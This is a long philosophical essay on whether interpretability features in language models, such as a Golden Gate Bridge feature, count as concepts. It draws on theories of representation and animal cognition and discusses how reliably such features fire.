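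Training is also somewhat like designing a thermostat, because engineers choose the text and the measure of error. A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), argues that the functions of an AI system's parts come from what people design, deploy or use the system for, and not from its training history. On this view, if people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if it was trained to predict words. A part's function is then whatever it does to help answer those questions.

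According to the abstract, people can give a function to something they do not know exists. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals' function was to form plates. The abstract also appeals to the aims of interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know how a model performs its current tasks, regardless of what its parts did during training.

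This proposal allows features to misrepresent, but it weakens the contrast with thermostats, because a feature would get its function from people's purposes, as the thermostat's strip does. A change in those purposes could then change what the feature represents even if nothing in the model changed. If learning is to separate features from thermostats, features must get their functions from training.

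### Dretske's earlier account of concepts

Dretske's earlier account of concepts, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), relies on a distinction between two ways of carrying information. A photograph of a robin on a fence carries the information that there is a bird on the fence, but it also shows the bird's species, posture and breast colour. A reliable observer who says only "There's a bird on the fence" conveys that information without the details. Dretske says that the photograph carries it in analog form and the observer's remark carries it in digital form.

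Dretske thinks perception, like a photograph, carries a lot of detail. To classify what it perceives, a system has to discard most of that detail, so that a robin and a heron produce the same internal state. That state also carries the information that the thing is an animal, because all birds are animals. Dretske identifies the state's content with the most specific information it carries, so the concept is of birds, not animals. For the state to count as a concept, the system must also have developed this type of state by learning to pick out the relevant information, and the state must help control what the system does.

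The thermostat also discards detail, because its contact is either open or closed whatever the exact temperature, but it did not learn to do so. A network feature has a better claim to being a concept. When a model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge, its whole state is like the photograph, since it registers the language, the tone and much else. The bridge feature is more like the observer's remark, because very different descriptions activate it. However, the feature is not perfectly digital, since its strength varies with the input, and no researcher has shown that it meets Dretske's requirement of a probability of one.

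Learning is also supposed to explain how someone can misapply a concept. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the theory, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period. Suppose a child learns to recognise birds by looking at robins and sparrows while a parent corrects her. If a bat later sets off the state she developed, the state still means "bird", so she has misapplied the concept.

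But if a bat would also have set off that state during the lessons, the state carried at most the information that there was a bird or a bat, so the child is not mistaken when a bat sets it off later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem, to Jerry Fodor. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, Slater concludes that appealing to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

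The theory is easier to apply to a network in one respect, because engineers can say exactly when they stopped changing its weights, whereas it is hard to say when a child stops learning what birds are. This does not solve the disjunction problem. If a replica of the bridge would have activated the feature on the last day of training, the feature carried only the information that the input involved the bridge or a replica.

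### The users of a signal

Ruth Millikan's theory does not require perfect information. Like Dretske, she bases content on function. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, she uses "function" as biologists do, for something that depends on a thing's evolutionary history and not on what it is now disposed to do, so a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. Unlike Dretske, who starts from what a signal indicates, Millikan starts from the mechanisms that use the signal. The signal's content is the condition that had to hold for those mechanisms to do their job in the way that led to their survival.

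One of her examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, causing other beavers to dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there really was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. If a beaver loses one unit of feeding by diving and the equivalent of a thousand by failing to dive from a real predator, diving is worthwhile as long as more than one slap in a thousand is accurate. A signal can therefore be worth using without indicating anything in Dretske's strict sense. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concluded that Dretske had failed to combine correlation and function into a theory of representation, though he thought the failure pointed towards a better one.

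On Millikan's theory, the firing in the frog means food, because the mechanisms that aim and shoot the tongue did their job when there was food in front of the frog. When a black disk on a magnet sets off the firing, it misrepresents the disk as food. Karen Neander also bases content on evolved functions, but she puts more weight on what sets off the signal. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, she takes the corresponding states in toads to represent small, dark, moving things. On her view, the disk causes no error. Both philosophers think that the state represents something, though they disagree about what.

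In a language model, the later layers use the features computed by earlier ones. The main phase of training adjusted these later layers to predict the next word, so a follower of Millikan would ask what had to be true for their response to the bridge feature to improve the prediction. The text may only have had to be of a kind in which certain words tend to come next. In that case, the feature would represent something about text rather than a bridge.

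Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a similar worry about features that together seem to form a map. Some models' internal states for colour words are arranged roughly like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. But people may use the words for similar colours in similar ways, and the model may only be exploiting that pattern of use. Williams holds that the arrangement represents the colours only if its match with them explains the model's success at some task. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, adds that the network needs operations that use the arrangement. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier tokens, can do this because they compute how closely states match one another.

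### Criteria for language models

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) try to show how a model's states could be about the world even if the model has only processed text. They say that a state must carry information about something, and that selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. The information can come indirectly, through the writing of people who have seen the bridge, just as most of us know about ancient cities only through other people's accounts. The history of selection or learning makes misrepresentation possible, because a state whose function is to detect something is in error when it fires in that thing's absence.

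Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the later training in which developers reward a model for giving helpful and accurate answers. In a 2026 post about the paper, they explain that success in this phase depends on how the world is, and not just on which words usually come next. If a model is rewarded for saying correctly which strait the Golden Gate Bridge crosses, states survive the training because they carry information about the bridge. They make the claim more tentatively for training on text prediction alone, where they find it most plausible in narrow domains such as board games.

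The argument from fine-tuning is weaker where human raters have false beliefs. Raters reward answers they believe to be accurate, so in these cases training favours states that track their beliefs rather than the facts. Features can still be about the world, since raters are usually right about things like the location of bridges, but it is harder to say what a feature represents on subjects where raters are often wrong.

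Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post, objected that an industrial controller, which engineers tune to hold a temperature or a speed steady, also has internal states that exist because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states represent something, because they deny that representing something entails having a mind or understanding language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what their argument achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Their argument would at least allow researchers to call a feature's firing mistaken, which would make no sense if the firing were merely correlated with something.

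Other criteria depend less on history. Goldstein and Levinstein examine several conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including the requirement, which they take from Fodor, that a representation have causal powers. They illustrate it with Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes, separate networks that predict the board position from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of the squares.

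This result does not show that Othello-GPT itself keeps track of the board, because its activity must carry information about the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could have computed the position from them. The researchers therefore altered the activity so that, for example, a black disc would register as white. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the information was in a form that the model used.

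Yetman uses Othello-GPT to argue against the idea that language models merely look up stored answers. When the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data, 99.98 per cent of the model's moves were still legal on a test set that included those games. This result and the interventions together are evidence that a state carrying information about the board helps produce robust behaviour, as Yetman's four conditions require.

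Those conditions do not require that misrepresentation be possible. Yetman points out that a visitor who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as another visitor finds her way. Because accuracy does not guarantee success, Yetman sees no need to explain success by accurate representation and failure by misrepresentation. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, think something is a representation only if it can be wrong.

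If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the new network would behave identically, and its features would have the same causal roles. By Yetman's conditions, those features would represent the same things as the trained model's. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, they would represent nothing, at least until further training gave them a function. Yetman's conditions therefore support the claim that use makes the difference, but not the claim that the use must be learned.

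Beckmann and Queloz come closest to claiming that features are concepts. They emphasise what Millikan calls same-tracking, which is recognising one thing through its different appearances. Someone who knows a friend's face, voice and handwriting can use what she learned from his letter when she next meets him. Similarly, a feature that responds to both "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge lets later layers treat the two alike. Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to affect what the model does, and they cite steering as evidence of this.

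They add that people can apply a concept correctly or incorrectly, and offer two ways a model could meet this condition. People might assess how the model applies the concept, as they do in training and use, or training might give the feature a function, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. Even so, Beckmann and Queloz describe features as functionally analogous to concepts. They treat conceptual understanding as the lowest of three levels, below a grasp of particular facts and a grasp of general principles. Their evidence supports the claim that a feature does part of what a concept does for a person, and their view does not require the feature to do everything a concept does.

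### Representation without concepts

The frog's fibre has nearly everything these accounts require of a feature. It carries information, evolution gave it a function, other parts of the frog use it to catch food, and on Millikan's view it can be wrong. If this were enough for a concept, the frog would have a concept of food. Someone who finds that absurd can accept that these arguments all show that features represent things, and still deny that any feature is a concept.

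Dretske could answer that the frog did not learn to use its fibre, but individual learning does not seem to be enough for a concept either. Imagine a thermostat with sensors for light, sound and movement, whose owner presses a button whenever she wants heat. After a month it has learned to start the furnace when there is movement in the hallway before seven, without waiting for the button. The movement sensor's signal at that hour indicates that she is getting up, and the signal came to start the furnace because it indicates this. Hardly anyone would conclude that the thermostat has a concept of getting up.

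Dretske might object that the thermostat's learning serves its designers' purposes, but so does a language model's. Similar examples in animals involve no designer. A sea slug can learn to pull in its gill at a light touch if the touch has repeatedly come just before an electric shock. Its response has changed because of what the touch signalled in its own life. But this change is no evidence that the slug can think about shocks when nothing is touching it, or draw any other conclusion from the touch.

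A defender could accept that the slug has a very simple concept, since theories of the mind have to allow for simple cases and concepts may come in degrees. But then calling a feature a concept would mean much less than it seemed to, because having a concept would no longer imply the abilities people expect of someone who knows what a bird is.

A more promising reply, as with the parrot, is that the slug has learned one response, while a language model has millions of features that affect one another. This difference seems important, but it lies in how the system's states work together. A feature could have a long history of learned use without working together with others in the way that thinking requires.

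## The view that a concept takes further abilities

A sea slug that has learned to pull in its gill at a touch can't use what it has learned for anything else. Several philosophers would accept that the slug's state represents the coming shock but deny that the slug has a concept of shocks. They disagree about which further abilities a concept requires. Many of them write about animals, which can't report their thoughts, so they tend to describe these abilities in terms an experimenter could test.

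### Recognising something as dead

Workers of the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. The biologist E. O. Wilson reported that they do the same with scraps of paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and with almost any object dabbed with oleic acid, a chemical found in decaying ants. They even carry off live nestmates that have the acid on them.

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, say that the ants recognise dead nestmates but do not recognise them as dead. In an ordinary nest, anything that smells of oleic acid is dead, so the smell picks out the right objects, but the ant relies on the smell alone. People use many signs of death and can revise how much weight to give each one. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, a missing pulse has been evidence of death but not proof. Someone who has mistaken a drugged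 man for a corpse will check more carefully next time. Allen and Hauser conclude that people represent death separately from the perceptual information they use as evidence for it.

Responding to a more complicated set of cues would not be enough for having a concept either. In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck a key according to whether a picture contained a tree. Some pictures showed only part of a tree or a distant tree, and others showed near misses such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons did well, although the tree pictures had no simple visual element in common, and many people cited the result as proof that pigeons have concepts. Allen and Hauser compare the pigeon to someone who can pick the distributors out of a heap of engine parts by their shape but doesn't know what a distributor is. Once she learns what it does, she can identify one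 with an unfamiliar shape and may reject a dummy that merely looks right. A network feature that fires for every description of the Golden Gate Bridge could likewise respond to the right cues without being a concept of the bridge.

Allen and Hauser suggest two signs that an animal has a concept: it can take information from different kinds of perception and use it in a range of situations, and it can change what it counts as evidence. They illustrate the first sign with a proposed experiment on vervet monkeys, which look towards a hidden loudspeaker when it plays their own infant's distress call. A mother who had watched a leopard carry her infant away would hear a recording of the infant's call a few days later. If she looks towards the loudspeaker as before, the experimenters learn nothing about whether she has a concept of death. If she starts searching, she may believe that the infant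 is nearby, or the call may have startled her. If she ignores the call, she seems to have used what she saw to cancel her response to what she hears. But she may have been too busy to notice it, and Allen and Hauser admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret.

The frog's fibre helps it catch prey but cannot take into account that an object is a disk on a magnet. A network would show the first sign if a single bridge feature helped it give the bridge's location, translate a sentence about the bridge and identify a false claim about it. Researchers could test for the second sign by telling the model that a film crew has built a full-size copy of the bridge near Vancouver and that all the following photographs come from the set. If the model has a concept of the bridge, either the feature or the layers that read it should stop treating the photographs as evidence of San Francisco.

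### Seeing green as a colour

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels built on this work in a theory of concepts that does not require language. In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), they try to separate concepts both from simpler representations and from full thoughts. Their conditions for having the concept "red" come to this:

- The animal recognises red in a range of different objects.
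- It can also register other properties of the same object, such as being square.
- Something other than the redness can make it attend to the redness and not to the shape.
- It represents red as a colour, so that red belongs with green and blue and not with round and square.

Their best evidence comes from Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg. Pepperberg would show Alex an object, such as something green and round, and ask either "What color?" or "What shape?" He answered "green" to the first and "round" to the second. The object was the same both times, so it cannot have determined the answer by itself, whereas Brandom's parrot does not have to choose between answers.

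*Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, which adopts the theory, explains that it is not enough for extra information to change the response, because the information might only switch between two fixed pathways. Hunger probably works this way in frogs. A frog may let a fly pass when it is well fed, but hunger does not lead it to classify the fly by one property instead of another. Each of Pepperberg's questions, by contrast, stood for a category, and Alex had to find the property that belonged to it.

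Language models easily answer questions about the colour and shape of a green ball, but a correct answer does not show that a green feature produced it. To show that, ablating the green feature should disrupt the model's answer about colour without changing its answer about shape. To test the fourth condition, researchers could replace the green feature with a red or blue one. The answer about colour should then depend on which colour feature is active, while the answer about shape should stay the same.

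A sorting machine in a toy factory might also seem to pass. It has a camera and a dial that can be set to colour or shape, and it sorts blocks into bins accordingly. Newen has since added requirements. In *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*, Marchi and Newen (2024) hold that recognising and categorising are necessary for a concept but not sufficient. If recognition alone were enough, they point out, nobody could distinguish having a concept from the selective responses of "many simple and inflexible biological and artificial systems". On their view, a young child who generalises about the colour and texture of a toy car does not yet have the concept of a car. She must also know the cluster of properties typical of cars and be able to tell cars from toy dogs and dolls.

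Marchi and Newen describe a concept as a mental file, a store of linked information about how something looks, feels and behaves, together with a system for weighting and using that information. Two people can have the same information about water on file but different concepts of it, because they use the information differently. One may count anything clear, tasteless and drinkable as water. The other may count only what has the same chemical make-up as the water in our lakes, which would exclude a perfect lookalike with a different chemistry. If this is right, researchers could not tell which of the two concepts a model has from a list of the texts that most strongly activate a water feature. They would have to see what the model does when it reads about the lookalike.

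The factory machine stores almost no information about colours, so it fails this test. But Marchi and Newen do not say how much information is enough. They think crediting someone with a concept is worthwhile only if it helps to predict a cluster of flexible but systematic behaviour. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) reports that flexibility is also the first of four criteria for animal belief that Newen proposed with Tobias Starzak. It names chimpanzees, scrub jays and crows among the animals that have beliefs.

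### Noticing one's own mistakes

Colin Allen later put a different ability at the centre. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, quotes the proposal that Allen made in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). It is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X, such as a tree, whenever three things are true of it:

1. It systematically distinguishes some Xs from some non-Xs.
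2. It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
3. It can learn to distinguish them better because it detects those errors.

Allen offered these as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition. He compared them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is good grounds for suspecting murder but neither necessary nor sufficient for guilt. But he also claimed that only an internal representation could explain the ability to detect errors. To notice that it has mistaken a bush for a tree, an animal must compare how the thing looked with some standard that does not depend on how things look at that moment.

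Donald Davidson had drawn a stricter conclusion from the importance of error. He argued that nobody can have a belief without the idea that it might be false, and that this idea requires language. Someone who is surprised to find no coin in their pocket realises that their belief was false. On Davidson's view, a dog barking up a tree cannot think that a cat is there, however well it tells cats from other animals. Allen requires only that the animal detect its mistake, not that it have thoughts about its own beliefs. Parellada prefers this standard because it allows vervet monkeys to have beliefs about the world while denying them beliefs about beliefs. He adds that Allen presented his criteria as empirical but was in fact proposing a way of understanding what an animal concept is.

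Frogs can be very bad at learning from mistakes. In the 1940s Roger Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down in their sockets, and the frogs kept striking at flies in the wrong direction. Toads do better with stinging prey, and may refuse bees after snapping one up. The sting changes the toad's behavior, but the toad may never detect that it has misclassified anything. Researchers have looked for something closer to self-monitoring in other species, including apes, capuchins, a dolphin, macaques, pigeons and rats (Smith, Beran and colleagues, *Animal Metacognition*). In a typical task the animal can decline a difficult trial, which requires some sensitivity to the risk of error but not the discovery of an error it has already made.

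Training improves how a network sorts, but it does not meet Allen's second condition, because the training procedure detects the errors from outside the network. A better test would use a finished model. Suppose a model reads about a red suspension bridge at the mouth of a bay and its Golden Gate Bridge feature fires. A few lines later, the text mentions the Tagus, the river that runs through Lisbon, which also has a red suspension bridge. The model would detect its error if the feature's activation fell and the model revised what it had said, without anyone pointing out the mistake. It would meet the third condition if it then became slower to settle on San Francisco when it read about other red bridges in the same conversation. An apology alone would be poor evidence, because a model can learn from its training text when people apologise.

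Even a system that passes this test might lack a concept. A spam filter could check each verdict against the user's address book, count a flagged message from a friend as an error and adjust its settings. It would satisfy all three of Allen's conditions, yet few people would say it has a concept of spam. Allen could accept this, since he never claimed that the conditions were sufficient, but his claim that only something like a concept can explain error detection looks too strong.

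### Thinking about what is absent

All these conditions concern how an animal responds to things in front of it. In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz instead distinguishes concepts from mere detectors by whether the organism can activate them from within. He agrees with Dretske that a concept represents partly by detecting. But he also holds that perception leaves traces in long-term memory, which we can reactivate to represent something absent, as when someone sitting in her kitchen thinks of herons. A cell in the early visual system that responds to edges is not a concept, because the scene in front of the eyes controls when it fires.

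Prinz's account is probably the most favourable to network features among the stricter accounts, because he already regards concepts as a sort of detector. The frog's fibre clearly fails his condition, since a moment of darkness can make it stop responding to an object that is still there.

It is less clear what activation from within would mean for a language model, which does nothing until it receives text. But human thoughts have causes too, and a friend's question may start someone thinking about herons. The condition requires only that the thought can occur without a heron, a picture of a heron or any other sign of one. The Golden Gate Bridge is never in front of a language model, so the condition would seem too easy to meet if the bridge only had to be physically absent. Words about the bridge play the same role for a text model as a moving spot does for the frog. The feature must therefore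 become active when the text does not describe or mention the bridge, and it must do so because the model needs it for the task.

A user might ask how to drive from Sausalito to San Francisco. The usual route crosses the Golden Gate Bridge, so a feature for the bridge may fire before the model has written anything about it. But the feature may fire only because the two place names often occur near the word "bridge". As a control, researchers could ask the model to compare house prices in the two places. If the feature fires for the route but not for the prices, the names alone cannot explain it. Steering would not show that the model can activate the feature on its own, because the researcher supplies the activation. Telling the model to think about the bridge while writing about something else is also an imperfect test, because the instruction mentions the bridge.

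Elisabeth Camp argues that a creature whose representations arise only in response to what they represent can react very cleverly but cannot plan. To reason about how to get what it wants, a creature must represent a situation that does not exist yet and the steps that would bring it about. A chimpanzee seems to do this when it strips a twig before reaching a termite mound. But in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp says that activation without a stimulus is not enough for conceptual thought. A thinker must also be able to combine its representations in many ways while the things they represent are absent. She thinks that the two abilities together are necessary and sufficient for conceptual thought, and that neither depends on language.

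### Putting thoughts together

Gareth Evans gave the best-known version of the demand for combination, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It holds that if someone can think that *a* is F and has the concept of being G, she must be able to think that *a* is G. If she can also think about *b*, she must be able to think that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the heron is asleep and that the bridge is wet can also think that the heron is wet. Evans's reason was that a thought is the joint exercise of separate abilities. Someone who could think that the heron is asleep, but could not think anything else about herons or about sleep, would have a single, indivisible response to one situation and would lack the concepts of heron and sleep.

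Evans's generality constraint does not require the resulting thoughts to be true or sensible, although he allowed an exception for combinations that may not make sense at all, such as a number's being asleep. The constraint concerns whether a person can form certain claims, whereas Brandom's demand for inferential articulation concerns which claims she can infer from others.

Being able to combine concepts greatly reduces how much a system has to learn. A creature with concepts of a thousand things and a thousand properties can form a million simple thoughts from those two thousand concepts, whereas it would need a million detectors if each situation required its own. The frog seems to have only a few detectors, and nothing suggests that it can combine whatever represents prey with a representation of being asleep, being behind the rock or not being there.

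Vervet monkeys are a harder case. They give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes and respond suitably to each, for example by running up a tree when they hear the leopard call. In a discussion of Shea's theory of representation, Camp describes this pattern as a set of parallel connections, in which each type of predator leads to its own representation, which leads to its own type of action. She agrees that this is a system, but calls its systematicity "quite thin" because each type of representation is an independent unit. Such a system could gain a fourth alarm call without changing the others. A network with millions of features could be arranged in the same way, with each feature linked to its own typical continuations, so the number of features does not show that a network meets the constraint.

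The simplest way for features to combine would not be enough. Suppose a model represents "a red square and a blue circle" by adding up the directions for its four features:

d(red) + d(square) + d(blue) + d(circle)

Suppose a model represents "a red square and a blue circle" by adding its directions for red, square, blue and circle. It would get the same sum for "a blue square and a red circle", so the sum does not specify which shape is red. To distinguish the two phrases, the model has to bind each colour to its shape. A language model might do this by placing red in its state for the word "square" and blue in its state for the word "circle". Researchers could then swap the two colour features and leave the rest of each state unchanged. If the model then treats the square as blue, it has a way of combining colours with shapes.

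Researchers should also try combinations that are unlikely to occur in the training text. A prompt could describe a violin made of frozen soup that is left in the sun. If the features for violins and for frozen things work together as Evans requires, the model should predict that the violin will melt and can't then be played. One success could be luck, so researchers would need to test many features in many pairings. A model that combines common properties freely but fails with rare ones would not meet Evans's requirement, but it could still meet Camp's, which is for many combinations, not all.

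Evans would probably reject Beckmann and Queloz's ordering of their levels of understanding, in which forming a feature for Michael Jordan comes before linking him to being a basketball player. For Evans, someone has no concept of Jordan until she can think such things about him. On his view, a feature that recognised Jordan under every description but had no such links would be only a very good detector.

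### Whether there is a line to cross

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that it could believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that nobody needs to mention these beliefs to understand a thermostat. But he thought a theory of belief would be simpler if it included such trivial cases, just as the number system is simpler with zero and one, even though nobody needs numbers to count an empty set or a single object.

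Daniel Dennett reaches a similar conclusion from how we predict behaviour. We often predict what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. In *True Believers* (1981), he observes that a simple thermostat hardly warrants this treatment. Little about its mechanism is specific to temperature, since with a different sensor and output it could control the water level in a tank. If engineers let it sense the temperature in several ways, detect whether anyone is at home and order its own fuel, each addition leaves fewer things that its internal states could be about and makes talk of beliefs more useful for predicting what it does. Dennett says there is no point in this process at which the device suddenly starts to represent the world.

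John Searle thought that McCarthy had refuted himself by attributing beliefs to thermostats. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that the study of the mind begins with facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that a theory that denies this is no longer about the mind. He argued that if a thermostat had beliefs as we do, it should make sense to ask whether they were dogmatic or superstitious.

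One answer to Searle is that theories sometimes overturn what everyone took to be an obvious fact, as when biologists reclassified whales from fish to mammals. But that change made sense of whales' lungs and milk, while McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat explains nothing about it that engineers did not already know. Dennett has a better answer, because he can concede that thermostats have no beliefs and keep the rest of his view. Searle's examples, which also include telephones and adding machines, show that some things have no beliefs, but not that a sharp line separates those things from us. Similarly, some people are bald and others are not, even though no particular number of hairs separates the two groups.

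Searle could reply that Dennett describes what is useful to an observer and not what the system has. Allen and Hauser have a similar complaint. They read Dennett as saying that science will eventually replace talk of mental states with other descriptions, such as neurophysiological ones, and they think it more reasonable to treat an animal's mental states as real things that need explaining. Dennett later argued that the patterns we pick out by talking about mental states are real, since someone who ignored them would miss regularities in behaviour. In a neural network, researchers can also look for the internal states that produce the behaviour.

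The graded view still does little to support calling a feature a concept. McCarthy and Dennett attribute beliefs to whole systems, and attributing sophisticated beliefs to a network could be justified even if none of its features matched any single concept. A single scale may also be unable to capture how systems differ. A system might combine features freely but never detect its own mistakes, while an animal might learn from its mistakes but be unable to think about anything absent. Listing the abilities separately is therefore more informative. The frog entries in the table below concern its response to prey. The last column is blank because only experiments on features can fill it.

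| Condition | Thermostat | Frog | Adult human | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable response | Yes | Yes | Yes, with mistakes | |
| Learned use | No, an engineer connected the strip | Little, the wiring is mostly inherited | Yes | |
| Varied use | No, it only switches the furnace | Little, it serves to catch prey | Yes | |
| Activation without a stimulus | No | No sign of it | Yes | |
| Recombination | No | No sign of it | Yes | |
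| Error correction | No | Little, though toads learn to refuse bees | Yes, though not always | |

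## What a feature's firing tracks

Both sides of the dispute assume that features fire reliably for the things researchers name them after. If features are poor detectors, the comparison with a thermostat overstates their reliability.

Reliability has two parts. A feature's specificity is how often the property is present when the feature fires, which statisticians call precision. Its sensitivity is how often it fires when the property is present. A smoke alarm that sounds for every fire but also whenever someone burns toast has high sensitivity and low specificity. If it sounded only for fires but missed half of them, the reverse would be true.

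### The evidence for the bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature was by drawing about 1,000 of its activations from the autoencoder's training text. They used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score each one on a scale from unrelated to the bridge to a clean fit with the feature's description, and checked some of the scores by hand. The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers had picked this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about the average feature.

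Weak activations seem to be far more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post by another interpretability researcher, notes that Opus rated text at the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The post puts the share of activations that fit the name at under 10 per cent, an estimate made by eye from a published graph. It compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes only an extreme case.

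Templeton and colleagues were less worried about weak activations, because the largest ones have the most effect on what the model writes. To explain the pattern, they suggested that an activation's strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is present, or how central an example the text is. They also suggested that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly.

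The feature fires on pictures of the bridge even though the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. They also tested it on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Russian, Greek, Vietnamese and other languages, after removing any English in parentheses. In every case the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

These sentences were the only check on sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues admitted they had found hard to measure. Nobody had a good way to collect an unbiased sample of text about a subject. A feature might also represent something narrower than its name suggests, in which case it should not fire on much of the text that the name seems to cover.

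### What features miss

Turner, Jermyn and Batson studied the problem that July in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work. They had Claude rate snippets of text for their relevance to a subject and kept those that scored at least nine out of ten. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire anywhere in most of these snippets. For example, the brain science feature did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, which scored ten for brain science, and the tourist attraction feature did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat.

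Other features fired on some of the text that these features missed. For example, one fired very close to the word "brain", where the original feature often did not. Turner and colleagues suggested that several features may cover a subject together, each responding to a different way of writing about it.

Some of the apparent misses may come from bad names. The strongest examples for the brain science feature are mostly about books and courses on neuroscience, so a technical passage on nerve fibres may fall outside what it detects. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using names. They collected 15 snippets that activated a feature, gave them to a language model and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new snippets on which it fired.

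On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Most features therefore did well, but of 1,347 easily described features in one of the largest autoencoders, 82 fired on half of the new snippets or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new snippets were the problem, the researchers showed people snippets that had failed to activate a feature, without telling them so. People judged 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of snippets that had activated the feature.

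The averages probably overstate how well the features perform. Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens, and they dropped any that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. In the largest autoencoders this removed 79 per cent of the features. Their method also can't detect when a feature covers only part of what its name suggests, because the new snippets resemble the part it covers. If a feature named "coffee" fired only after the words "cup of", the language model would write more sentences containing "cup of", and the feature could get a perfect score. The high averages are therefore compatible with the misses that Turner and colleagues found. Most of the features tested respond reliably to something, but it may be narrower than the name suggests.

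The way researchers train autoencoders causes some misses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a feature that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", which has a feature of its own. Training penalises each feature in proportion to how strongly it fires, at a rate λ. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are at right angles and each has length one. If both features fire with a strength of one, the penalty is 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature pointing that way can rebuild the same state by firing with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that also includes "starts with S", which leaves a gap in the general feature. Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.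 Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, note that the gaps can look arbitrary to someone who knows only the feature's name.

In a case like this, the model itself may have registered the property. Its state for "short" can contain the information that the word begins with S, hidden only by the way the autoencoder divides up that state. Unlike a thermostat's strip, which is part of the thermostat, a feature is a second network's approximation of what is going on in the first. So when a feature doesn't fire, it is weak evidence that the model failed to register the property.

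### Why rare things cause false alarms

Most things researchers name features after are rare in ordinary text, which makes high specificity hard to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 100,000 mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a feature fires on 95 per cent of these mentions and 0.1 per cent of other tokens. In ten million tokens, the feature fires on 95 of the 100 mentions and on about 10,000 other tokens, so only about 1 per cent of its firings are correct.

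In general, if the property is present on a share p of tokens, and the feature fires on a share s of those and a share r of the others, then

specificity = sp / (sp + r(1 − p))

This feature is 950 times more likely to fire on a mention of the bridge than on any other token, so it separates the two very well. Still, 99 in 100 of its firings are on other tokens, because those tokens far outnumber mentions of the bridge.

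Ignoring weak activations helps. The table below continues the example, again with invented rates for ten million tokens, but includes only activations above a threshold.

| Activations counted | Share of mentions | Share of other tokens | Correct firings | False firings | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Above a medium threshold | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
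| Above a high threshold | 60% | 1 in 10 million | 60 | 1 | 98% |

With the high threshold, the feature is almost always right when it fires, but it misses 40 per cent of mentions instead of 5. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this trade-off for using a code-error feature as an alarm. A low threshold would give constant false alarms, and a high one would miss errors.
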